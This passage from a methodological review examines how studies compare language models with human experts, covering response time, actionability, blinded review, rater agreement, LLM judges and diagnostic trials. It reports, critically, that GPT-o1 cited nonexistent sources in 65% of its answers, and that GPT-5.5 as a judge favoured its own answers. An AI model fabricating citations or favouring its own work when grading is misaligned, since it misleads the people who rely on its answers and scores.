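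Patwardhan and colleagues do not report the same ratings for the professionals' losing work. People also give wrong diagnoses and insult customers, so we can't tell from the 3% whether GPT-5 is more dangerous than the experts it lost to. Comparing them would require a second round of grading, with failures from GPT-5 and the experts mixed together and unlabelled.

### Four kinds of time

**Model response time** runs from when someone sends a request to when the answer is complete. The provider's system normally logs it. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each task three times per model and averaged the recorded times. This figure is precise, but it excludes the time spent gathering the files, writing the request and reading the result.

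In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) timed a system of language models that comments on reports from security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The system took 196 seconds per report, while a manager's feedback takes more than 30 minutes on average. Each of the company's monitored environments produces only one or two reports a day that need such a review, so a manager would save at most about an hour a day, minus the time spent reading the system's comments.

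Expert working time is how long a person spends on the task, and researchers usually measure it by asking. For GDPval, professionals reported how long each task takes in real life, and others in the occupation checked and corrected the figures. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that these could be overestimates or underestimates. The resulting average is rough. Their analysis of speed puts it at 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, for the 220 tasks, but their summary of the tasks' characteristics puts it at 9.5 hours for the same set. In that summary, the median is 5 hours and the longest task took 100, so a few very long tasks have a large effect on the average.

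Self-reported times are less reliable when people give them from memory. In the study of skin reactions, reviewers estimated their average time per chart in a survey after finishing all their charts. They knew whether a language model had helped them, and those who enjoyed the help could easily have remembered the work as quicker than it was.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured review time with monitoring software, which doesn't rely on memory. Reviews averaged 109 minutes, counting only the first time each expert graded a given question. Experts would presumably have been quicker once they knew the task. The software can count a coffee break as work, and it will miss any thinking a grader does away from the computer.

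**Elapsed time** includes time spent in the queue. A hospital's records show when a patient had an X-ray and when the report appeared, and in LungIMPACT the median gap was 47 hours under the ordinary system. These times are exact, but they don't show how much of the gap was spent working. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes qXR, the program in the trial, as able to assess an X-ray within 30 seconds. The two figures aren't comparable, because one is a patient's wait and the other is a program's working time. Their ratio is more than 5,000, but the radiologist may have spent only a few minutes on the image.

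The time until someone can act includes the wait between the answer and the first step that depends on it, such as a scan, a payment or a vote. This is usually the figure decision-makers care about, but it is the hardest to attribute to the expert or the model because it also depends on when appointments, staff and other people are available.

### Timeliness

PHIA, like ODNI, requires analysis to arrive while its customers can still use it. To measure this, a researcher has to know when the analysis stops being useful. If there is a deadline, such as the grocer's board meeting, the measure is the share of answers that arrive before it. If there isn't, the researcher has to estimate how much value the analysis loses with each day of delay. A cancer diagnosis, for example, generally becomes less useful with each month that passes, though it never becomes worthless.

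Advice can also come at the wrong time. In *RESPONSE*, Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) collected advice on what to do in a disaster immediately, after a week and after a month. For a wildfire beside a highway, one contributor advised closing the roads into the area and mobilising firefighters. This is sensible while the fire is burning but useless a month later, so a grader would need to know which time the advice was for to score it. The contributors were members of the public, although environmental engineers checked a sample of their answers.

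Some studies use "timeliness" differently. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), it means how recent a report's references are, not whether the report arrived in time. Eleven doctoral students in computer science rated the references in machine-written reports on this measure, but they couldn't reliably judge those that showed no clear date.

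The LungIMPACT trial, which covered 93,326 X-rays, is a good test of whether faster work makes an answer more timely, because its researchers followed patients until well after the X-ray report. The software ran every day, but it moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue only on randomly chosen days.

| Median time from X-ray to | Ordinary queue | Suspicious X-rays first |
|---|---|---|
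| Radiologist's report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

(The diagnosis comes sooner than the CT scan because the rows cover different patients. Only 558 people had lung cancer, and more than 13,000 had a scan.)

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but no later step changed by more than chance would explain. The result for CT scans is fairly conclusive, because the 95% confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 7% in the typical time to a scan. The result for diagnosis is less certain because few patients had cancer, and a reduction of up to 17% remains possible. The English guideline calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, which hospitals achieved 241 times on days with the new queue and 236 times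 on the other days.

If the software read an X-ray in 0.3 seconds instead of 30, patients would save half a minute of a wait that lasts weeks, and no doctor would decide anything differently. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, quotes the trial's principal investigator, Nick Woznitza: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". Patients still had to hear the result, get an appointment for a scan and see a specialist.

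Faster reports can help. In an earlier, smaller trial, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022), Woznitza and colleagues found that the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32 when radiographers reported each X-ray immediately. This was probably because patients went on to a CT scan quickly, as the immediate report came with a route to a same-day scan. A report within minutes lets the hospital scan the patient that day if a scanner is free, whereas a report that takes 34 hours instead of 47 still arrives after the patient has gone home.

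### What counts as actionable

Definitions of actionability differ mainly in what the reader should be able to do. Okada and colleagues reviewed 13 public guidelines and interviewed 15 practitioners to learn what makes a good security report. Like EuroExec's graders, the practitioners wanted concrete steps, but they also emphasised priorities, so that a reader knows which actions are mandatory and which can wait until staff are available. The resulting checklist also covers whether the recipient could realistically carry out the requested actions. Under EuroExec's wording, a memo with forty dated tasks in no order of importance could earn full marks for actionability, though a security manager would probably send it back.

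Whether a report should recommend action also depends on the writer's role. One practitioner who reviewed the draft checklist objected that a security analyst's job is to assess an alert, not to prescribe the response. Intelligence analysts work under a stricter version of this rule. Under ODNI's directive, they are to address factors that affect opportunities for action but avoid advocating a policy. An intelligence report can therefore be fully actionable in ODNI's sense without recommending anything, but it would score badly on EuroExec's rubric.

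Students who receive feedback have to improve the work, not just approve it. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) evaluates feedback to students on many qualities, including whether it addresses the process behind the work and the student's ability to regulate their own learning. A comment that a paragraph is weak addresses neither. Okada and colleagues similarly measured how actionable comments on security reports were by asking whether the comments gave concrete points for improvement and advice that an analyst could reuse.

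Other definitions are looser. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, had 26 payments experts and five language models score explanations of why some types of shop carry more risk of fraud and disputed payments than others. One criterion was "practical applicability", which they define as usefulness for decisions about payment risk. Accuracy and completeness were separate criteria on the same rubric, but an inaccurate or incomplete explanation could hardly be useful for such decisions, so the scores are almost certain to overlap.

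Woznitza and colleagues count a finding on an X-ray as actionable if an expert would refer the patient because of it, for instance for a scan or to a specialist or family doctor. This is the clearest of these definitions because two experts can check whether they would make the same referral. The trial's abstract reports 6,750 X-rays with actionable findings, or 23.9%, but that figure appears to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. The recommendations add up to 4,994 of the 26,505 reviewed X-rays, or 18.8%.

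### Whether reviewers can separate it from general quality

In EuroExec, the correlation between an answer's actionability score and the average of its other four rubric scores was 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This was the highest correlation among the five qualities, and communication had the lowest, at 0.63. About two thirds of the variation in actionability scores is predictable from that average (0.82² ≈ 0.67).

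The correlation of 0.82 could come from a halo effect, in which graders form an overall impression of each answer and let it influence every score. It could also come from real differences between the models, because the gradings cover six models of very different strength, and a model that reasons better probably also writes better plans. Both may contribute.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, separates the two by estimating the score each piece of work deserves and measuring only the correlation that remains after accounting for it. He tested this with 12 language models grading 2,377 student essays. A common impression did influence the models' scores for different qualities, but its effect halved when a model scored each quality in a separate request. Human graders might respond differently, but Arnal and colleagues could easily have had some of EuroExec's graders score only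 actionability to see whether the 0.82 fell.

A low correlation between scores for two qualities doesn't prove that the rater can tell them apart, either. In *Dean of LLM Tutors*, human reviewers' scores for several qualities of feedback rose and fell together, while a language model's scores for most pairs of qualities were almost unrelated. The model may have been better at telling the qualities apart, but scoring some of them more or less at random, or giving nearly everything the same mark, would also produce correlations near zero.

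A better test is to change an answer's actionability and leave the rest alone. Okada and colleagues introduced defects into good security reports. One type of defect made the outcome non-actionable by removing things like concrete, prioritised steps. A language model that didn't know about the defects then scored the reports out of five. Scores on the criteria that the defect should affect fell by 1.0 on average, and scores on unrelated criteria fell by 0.1. So at least one LLM judge can notice missing actions without marking down everything else. Okada and colleagues call this a preliminary check, and they didn't repeat it with human graders.

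Three experienced practitioners compared two systems for commenting on reports, using 18 reports in all. For specificity and concreteness, they gave the more elaborate system 4.67 out of 5 and the simpler one 2.67. For accuracy, they gave the elaborate system 3.67 and the simpler one 4.00. One of them explained that the elaborate system sometimes made too much of minor issues. Three people are too few to establish which system was more accurate, but they clearly did not just give both qualities the same score. An LLM judge, working on a larger set of reports, preferred the elaborate system on both qualities. A study that relied only on the LLM judge would have missed the possibility that the more concrete advice was also less accurate.

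### Whether anyone acted, and whether it worked

All these scores are opinions about what a reader could do with an answer. A researcher can test this more directly by giving the memo to the people it is for and asking them to write down, separately, what they will do next. If the grocer's finance chief and head of property write down different things, the memo wasn't as clear as its graders thought. The researcher can also record what people did and how it turned out, but this takes longer.

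Suppose the board receives 20 recommendations from the strategist and 20 from the model over a year:

| | Strategist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Worked, of those carried out | 8 of 10 | 8 of 16 |
| Failed, of those carried out | 2 of 10 | 8 of 16 |

The model's advice is far more actionable if we measure only uptake, or how often people follow the advice. The board had eight successes from each source, but the model's advice also led to eight failures, compared with two from the human advice. People readily follow clear instructions that are wrong, so uptake is a poor measure unless the researcher also records the results.

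Good advice can also go unused for reasons unrelated to how it was written. In LungIMPACT, among patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the software marked 53 X-rays as abnormal that the radiologist reported as normal. The median wait for a diagnosis in these cases was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both identified an abnormality. Some of the software's marks may have been in the wrong place, but at least some patients probably waited because nobody acted on a correct warning.

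The board in the example also chose which recommendations to follow, and it may have been warier of the model's riskier ideas or of the strategist's dull ones. Comparing success rates only among the advice it accepted therefore isn't quite fair. A sounder design would randomly choose whose memo the board sees for each decision and count the results of every decision, including those where the board ignored the advice. LungIMPACT similarly chose the days at random, so its finding about CT scans deserves more weight than any rating of how useful the software seemed.

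## What do blinded expert reviewers add, and how far can they be trusted?

Human readers score most open-ended answers, and a reader's opinion of an answer depends partly on who they think wrote it. If the grocer's finance chief knows that a language model wrote one of the two memos, she may hunt for mistakes in it and forgive the same mistakes in the strategist's. In a blinded review, nobody tells the reviewers which memo the model wrote, so they have only the text to judge.

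### How much a label changes the score

Researchers can measure this effect by showing people the same text under different labels. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 write its own version of each of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They then asked 556 people and 13 language models which version better fitted the style. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

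| Labels shown | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's versions when they saw no labels but had no preference when they saw correct ones, so an unblinded study would have reported a tie. Swapping the correct labels shifted people's preferences by 13.7 percentage points and the language models' preferences by 34.3.

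Labels affect opinions of practical work as well as matters of taste such as literary style. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated advice as less reliable and less empathic when it was labelled as written by an AI. The difference was a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, which means that someone who saw the "human" label would give a higher reliability rating than someone who saw the "AI" label about 58% of the time. Advice labelled "human + AI" was rated no better than advice labelled "AI". The label made no difference to how easy participants found the advice to understand.

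Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Human or machine?*, found that master's students in translation gave lower scores to translations labelled as AI and revised them more, so a label can add to working time as well as lower scores. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated exam questions as less relevant and less well worded when they were labelled "ChatGPT-generated", but rated the questions an AI had actually written as slightly more relevant than the human ones. All the average ratings were between 5.4 and 6.0 out of 7, so neither difference matters much in practice.

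Practising experts have similar prejudices, at least about each other. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues gave 276 clinicians a description of a physician. The clinicians rated the physician's skill at 5.93 out of 7 if the description mentioned no AI, and at 3.79 if it said the physician used AI as the main tool for making decisions. They were rating a person rather than a text, so the effect on a memo could be much smaller.

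Labelling a text as AI-generated doesn't always change how people respond to it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about public policy, but the label attributed them to an "expert AI model", which may have reassured readers. Being persuaded by a message is also different from giving it a high mark. On balance, people seem to mark down work they believe a machine produced, usually by a small amount. Many of the differences between experts and models are also small, so blinding is worth the trouble.

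### The procedure

A researcher who wanted a blinded review of the grocer's two memos would take six steps.

1. Strip out anything that identifies the source, such as names, logos and file names. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, did this for 60 abstracts of urology studies, of which people had written 15 and language models 45.
2. Match the format and length. Hack and colleagues gave every abstract the same four headings and asked the models for 230 to 250 words, although 35 of the 45 came out longer.
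3. Shuffle the answers, so that reviewers can't learn that the model's memo always comes second.
4. Give each answer to at least two reviewers who had no part in writing it. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used three clinicians for each summary of a simulated patient record.
5. Record the reviewers' reasons. The written justifications in GDPval showed Patwardhan and colleagues that GPT-5 lost mainly through bad formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed the instructions.
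6. Once the scores are in, ask the reviewers to guess who or what wrote each answer.

It also helps to blind the person who does the statistics, as Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) did in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. In that study, 149 American physicians compared four AI systems' answers to questions that doctors had asked at work.

If the board asked for one page and the model wrote four, trimming the model's memo to one page in the second step hides a real fault. Matching the memos makes sense if the researcher wants to know whose reasoning is better, but the board may want to know which memo would have been more useful as delivered. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but left the style and content of the work unchanged.

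### How reviewers can recognise the model anyway

The outputs kept their original style, which gave reviewers clues about which model had produced them. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. GPT-5 also left black squares in more than half of its PDFs. A grader who had seen a few of these files could probably have recognised another from the same model.

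Citations can also reveal where an answer came from, because AI systems differ in what they cite and how. Feng and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on physicians who saw the answers without citations. But two of the five qualities these physicians rated were source quality and how easily they could verify the answer. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, had its largest lead on source quality, which the physicians must have judged from any guidelines and studies mentioned in the text.

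The guesses in step six show whether the blinding worked, but the percentage of correct guesses can mislead. The eight urologists in Hack and colleagues' study identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts as AI, which looks like pure chance. They also took 37.6% of the human abstracts for AI, however, so they were somewhat more likely to say "AI" when it was true. This gap is the better measure of a leak:

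| Abstracts by | Reviewers guessed "AI" | Gap from human abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 37.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 2.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 13.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 19.2 points |

The blinding worked well for Claude and less well for GPT-5.5. Reviewers who felt sure were right no more often than the others.

How well blinding works also depends on the reviewers. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users detect AI-written text accurately without any training, while people who rarely use language models detect it poorly and overrate their ability. As more professionals use these models daily for writing, expert reviewers who are easy to blind will probably become harder to find.

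Even reviewers who can't identify the source of an answer usually have a belief about it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) had 43 mental health clinicians rate answers to letters from a Swedish newspaper's advice column. The newspaper's experts had written some of the answers, and GPT-4 had written the others. The clinicians guessed the source correctly 45% of the time. On average, they rated the scientific quality of answers they believed were an expert's at 3.75 out of 5, and of answers they believed were an AI's at 2.93.

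Believing that an AI wrote an answer may have led the clinicians to score it lower, but they may instead have disliked the answer first and then decided that no expert could have written it. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-made pictures, ratings and guesses will be linked whichever the researcher asks for first, and only an experiment that changes one of them can show which causes the other. Either way, the clinicians' guesses were close to chance, so any favouritism helped both sources about equally and did little to distort the comparison between them.

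### What blinding leaves in place

Blinding removes only the biases that depend on knowing the source, and shuffling deals with those that depend on order. A reviewer who prefers long, polished or confident answers will still prefer them, and models write such answers easily. In Feng and colleagues' study, each of the four systems won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. Longer answers may deserve some of these wins because they have room for more correct detail, but a physician who is short of time may also mistake length for thoroughness.

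These physicians took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers on five qualities, whereas a comparison in GDPval took over an hour on average. Nobody can look up a guideline and read it properly in two minutes, so the physicians had to rely on what they already knew and how the answers read. They would have missed a wrong dose that was stated confidently if they didn't already know enough to spot it.

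### A small hospital study

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) compared blinded and unblinded ratings at an Israeli hospital. In the first stage, five physicians each put five problems from their own practice to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, and rated the answers knowing which model had given them. In the second stage, each physician sent five new problems to the researchers and got back four unlabelled answers to each, one from each model and one that a researcher had written by hand. The median rating of the models' answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90, so chance could easily explain the small differences).

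This is weak evidence that knowing the source makes no difference. The stages differed in their problems and in who questioned the model. In the first stage, physicians could ask up to ten questions about each problem, and the better answers they got might have offset a prejudice against AI. The sample was also probably too small to reveal a prejudice of ordinary size. By the study's own calculation, it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is nearly twice the effect of the label in the medical-advice experiment.

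In the blinded stage, the physicians rated the human answers higher than the models' on three of eight items: reliability (p = 0.042), new information (p = 0.034) and clarity (p = 0.010). The overall scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). Testing eight items makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. A standard correction would require a p-value below 0.006, and none of the three is that low. Each physician also supplied a fifth of the ratings, so one person's taste could have changed the result. The human answers may well have been better, but establishing that would take many more physicians. Even then, the result would apply only to researchers trained to review medical literature, since no specialist wrote any of the answers.

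Ben Shitrit and colleagues looked up the sources that each answer cited and found that 65% of GPT-o1's did not exist, yet the physicians were no less satisfied with its answers. OpenEvidence's sources were all real, but this did not raise its ratings. Across all the models, satisfaction had only a weak and inconsistent relationship with citation quality. Twenty-five answers per model in each stage are too few to rule out a modest effect, but physicians who had tried to look up GPT-o1's references would almost certainly have noticed that many did not exist. Blinded ratings therefore can't replace fact-checking, and a study meant to measure accuracy has to assign someone to check the facts and give them time to do it.

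### How often reviewers agree

If two qualified reviewers compare the same pair of memos and prefer different ones, at most one of them can be right about which is better. Inter-rater agreement measures how often, or how closely, reviewers' scores match. In GDPval it was 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues count two reviewers as agreeing fully if they give the same verdict, half if one prefers an answer and the other calls a tie, and not at all if they prefer different answers. Two reviewers who each picked an answer at random would score 50% on average.

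Arnal and colleagues measured agreement between EuroExec's graders with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of answer pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.34 for the graders' preferences and 0.43 for the rankings implied by their checklist marks. Ignoring ties, this means that two graders put 67% of pairs in the same order by preference and a little over 71% by checklist. EuroExec's graders therefore agreed about as often as GDPval's, who agreed 71% of the time, although a correlation of 0.34 sounds much worse.

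Other definitions can make agreement sound better than it is. Feng and colleagues count two physicians as agreeing if their ratings differ by at most one point on a five-point scale, and report agreement of 74% to 77%. Two people picking ratings at random would agree 52% of the time by that rule. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities rated and only 0.09 for verifiability.

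Graders agreed more on EuroExec's checklists than on preferences, probably because "does the memo compare labour costs?" leaves less room for opinion than "which memo is better?". Each grader's preferences closely matched their own rubric scores, with a tau of 0.77, so the graders seem to have had definite but differing opinions about the answers.

The averages still have some value despite these disagreements. Arnal and colleagues calculate that about 150 questions would have been enough to rank their six models reliably. They also found much the same order when they used only the ten harshest graders or only the ten most lenient, except that the harsh graders could not separate the top two models.

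### What disagreement does to a win rate

Disagreement can still distort the size of a lead. Suppose one answer in every pair really is better, there are no ties, and each reviewer picks the better answer with probability *q*, independently of the other reviewer. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 71% of the time, then

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71, so *q* ≈ 0.82

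Now suppose the model's memo really is better than the strategist's in 30% of cases. A reviewer will prefer the model's memo in most of those cases, and by mistake in some of the others:

observed win rate = 0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70 × 0.18 ≈ 0.37

The reviewers make mistakes in both directions, but the strategist wins more often, so more of the mistakes favour the model. Such errors always move the measured result closer to a tie, whichever side is better. By the same arithmetic, the 39% win rate that Patwardhan and colleagues report for GPT-5 would correspond to a true rate of about 33%.

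Adding reviewers brings the observed win rate closer to the true rate if they decide by majority. If three reviewers are each right 82% of the time, their majority verdict is right just over 91% of the time, and the observed win rate falls from 37% to about 33%. Averaging their separate verdicts would leave it at 37%. Adding more questions would not correct the error either, because it only makes the estimate more precise.

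The correction is valid only if one answer is actually better. If half the grocer's directors want a bold plan and half a cautious one, their disagreement is not error, and a 37% win rate reflects their preferences. Reviewers' mistakes are also not always independent. If two reviewers both favour longer answers, they will agree more often without being right more often, and the calculation will overestimate *q*. It is therefore safer to report the observed win rate alongside the level of agreement, and to treat the corrected figure as a rough indication of how far noise might have moved the observed rate.

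### Language models as judges

Expert reviewers are expensive and may not be available when a new model comes out. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers in place of a human reviewer. Patwardhan and colleagues built one from GPT-5 that agreed with their human experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other.

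The judge's five-point shortfall in agreement with experts implies a larger gap in accuracy. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a judge that agrees with the experts 65.7% of the time picks the better answer about 74% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert, so it makes nearly 50% more errors. The judge also agreed with experts less often when it assessed OpenAI's more capable models, and it could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, partly because it had no internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

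Other studies have found judges that agree with experts more closely than experts agree with each other. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), Artiles, Weiss and colleagues needed thousands of comparisons of machine-generated research ideas and reports, far more than they could ask experts to make. To test their judge, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and five of them assessed each of ten pairs of reports. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

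The sample is only ten pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%. If these figures were exact, each expert would be right 70% of the time and the judge 95%, which is hard to believe.

EuroExec gives stronger support because the judge, a DeepSeek model, graded all 413 questions. Its rankings agreed with individual graders' rankings at a tau of 0.47 to 0.51, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 between two graders. Arnal and colleagues dismiss the higher agreement as an artefact of the judge's exaggerated scores. The judge scored the best and worst models 1.82 points apart on the rubric, while people scored them 1.10 apart.

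Their explanation is unconvincing, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the answers, and stretching the scores does not change that order. A more likely reason is that the judge applies one standard more consistently than people do. In the worked example, a judge that never erred would agree with each reviewer 82% of the time, while the reviewers agree with each other only 71% of the time. Close agreement with experts is therefore some evidence that a judge makes fewer random errors, but the agreement could also come from consistently rewarding something most experts like, such as length.

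The exaggeration matters when a study uses a pass mark. DeepSeek's model ranked the six models in the same order as the human graders, but it gave each a checklist average 1 to 11 percentage points lower than the human graders did. GPT-5.5 averaged 58.4% from the human graders and 51.1% from DeepSeek's model. With a pass mark of 60%, a study that relied on this judge would probably have reported lower solve rates.

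LLM judges can also favour their own answers. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the physicians' comparisons, blinded to which system had written each answer. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but differed on the order of the rest. The physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last on accuracy, while GPT-5.5 as a judge clearly preferred its own answers. The average rank correlation (tau) with the physicians was −0.20 for GPT-5.5, 0.27 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. Combining the three judges did not help (−0.07). With only four systems to rank, swapping two neighbours changes tau by a third, so the exact values mean little. OpenEvidence also ran the survey that ranked its own product first, although outside academics analysed the results.

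Language models used as judges also need blinding, because researchers can't assume that they will ignore labels. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, labels swayed language models two and a half times as much as they swayed people. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found the opposite when the task was to judge fallacies in arguments, so the size of the bias probably depends on the task.

An LLM judge is best used to extend human grading. Experts can grade a random sample of the answers, and if the judge reproduces both their ranking and their average scores on that sample, it can grade the rest. The judge should come from a company whose models are not in the comparison, as the DeepSeek judge did in EuroExec. Experts also need to grade a new sample whenever a new model is added, because a judge that scored earlier models' answers well may miss the new model's mistakes.

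## What have the comparisons found?

Language models have beaten doctors at diagnosing patients from written records. Experienced dermatologists have beaten an AI system at naming skin lesions, and a research team has beaten six language models at producing a systematic review. In other studies, experts and models scored about the same, or the model was faster but made more mistakes. Few researchers timed both, so most results cover only accuracy.

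### Diagnosis in an emergency department

The best evidence in favour of a model comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), which used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. For each patient, OpenAI's model o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified hospital doctors) each wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that might explain the symptoms. They did this for three stages of the visit, using what the record contained at each stage. Two other attending physicians scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often a list scored 4 or 5, which means it included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

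| | Triage on arrival | Seen by emergency physician | Admission to ward or intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right or nearly right for 51 of the 76 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. At admission, it led the better physician by only two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission.

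The two physicians' scores also differed, by 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the stage. If a third doctor had outscored Physician 1 by the same margin that Physician 1 outscored Physician 2, that doctor would have nearly matched o1 at the second stage and beaten it at admission. Two doctors are too few to show how doctors in general would have done.

Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding successful because one reviewer answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. But the first reviewer guessed the source of the remaining 16.4% and was right for 15.2% of all lists, or about 93% of the guesses. This reviewer could apparently recognise the source of about one list in six. That is probably too few to produce a 12-point lead, but the blinding was less complete than the "can't tell" rates suggest. The two reviewers gave the same score 54% of the time (κ = 0.51).

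The result also covers a narrower task than emergency medicine. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release that said the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The doctors and the model gave second opinions from a record, and nobody used those opinions to treat a patient. Brodeur and colleagues make much the same point. Emergency staff mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. A patient with chest pain, for example, will get a heart tracing whether or not anyone has written down the right diagnosis.

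### Older cases and a stronger claim

Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview, an early version of the model, several sets of teaching cases that doctors had answered in previous studies.

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the reasoning (perfect scores) | 20 | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
| Deciding what to do next (median score) | 5 | 89% | 34% |
| Diagnosing never-published cases (median score) | 6 | 97% | 74% |

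The 34% figure is for physicians who could use ordinary references such as web search. After allowing for differences between cases and between doctors, the model scored 48 points higher than they did, with a 95% confidence interval from 38 to 59. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the comparison used only five cases, which cover very little of medicine. On the six never-published cases, the model's estimated lead was 20 points, with an interval from just below zero to 41, so it may not have been better than the physicians. The model also had no significant lead in listing the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss, which is arguably the most important test.

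The paper's abstract says that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments", which is a little too strong given these two results. An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), described the model's abilities as superhuman throughout. Its emergency figures were almost the same, but came from 79 patients instead of 76.

Models may score highly on published cases because they remember them from training. On 143 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78.3% of the time. The rate was 79.8% for cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% for later ones. Only about 34 cases were in the later group, so this comparison could easily miss a modest benefit from memory. The emergency records were never published, which is one more reason to give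 them the most weight.

Microsoft has announced an even larger lead for its diagnostic system, which simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. A hospital can't work out from this ratio how often the system is right, since 90% against 40% and 20% against 9% are both more than double. The reported lead is also over general physicians, not the specialists to whom they would refer many complex cases.

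### Sending patients with rare diseases to the right specialist

Which people the models are compared with matters even more in Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*. They turned 78 published case reports into summaries of what a hospital could learn on a patient's first visit. Fourteen language models, three nurses and three computer science graduates with no medical training each chose one of 30 specialties for every patient. Two clinicians had agreed on the acceptable specialties for each patient, sometimes more than one.

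The models chose an acceptable specialty 59.8% of the time on average, compared with 49.1% for the nurses and 45.7% for the graduates. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 65.6%, and the best nurse reached 52.6%. The models' lead over the nurses is statistically significant for these cases, although some of the models may have trained on the published reports.

The nurses scored only 3.4 points higher than the graduates, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = .27). All three nurses had more than five years' experience, but little of it involved rare diseases. If their training gave them no measurable advantage over people who had none, then outscoring them isn't evidence that the models perform at an expert's level. The study doesn't show how a rare-disease specialist would have scored.

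The models took an average of 30 seconds a case and the nurses 43, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .52). The average is not very informative, because a hospital would install one model, and the models ranged from 3 to 154 seconds. GPT-5.1 was about 14 times as fast as the nurses. The slowest model, a version of Qwen3 that writes out long reasoning before it answers, took more than three times as long as the nurses. The other models averaged about 20 seconds.

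This extra reasoning did not make Qwen3 more accurate. Over all 629 cases in the study's five collections, the reasoning version took 162 seconds a case and was right 66.7% of the time. The standard version took 40 seconds and was right 69.6% of the time. Song and colleagues caution that they timed people and models differently. They divided the length of each person's whole session, which would include any pauses, by the number of cases, but timed each request to a model separately.

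### Agreement with specialists on cancer research

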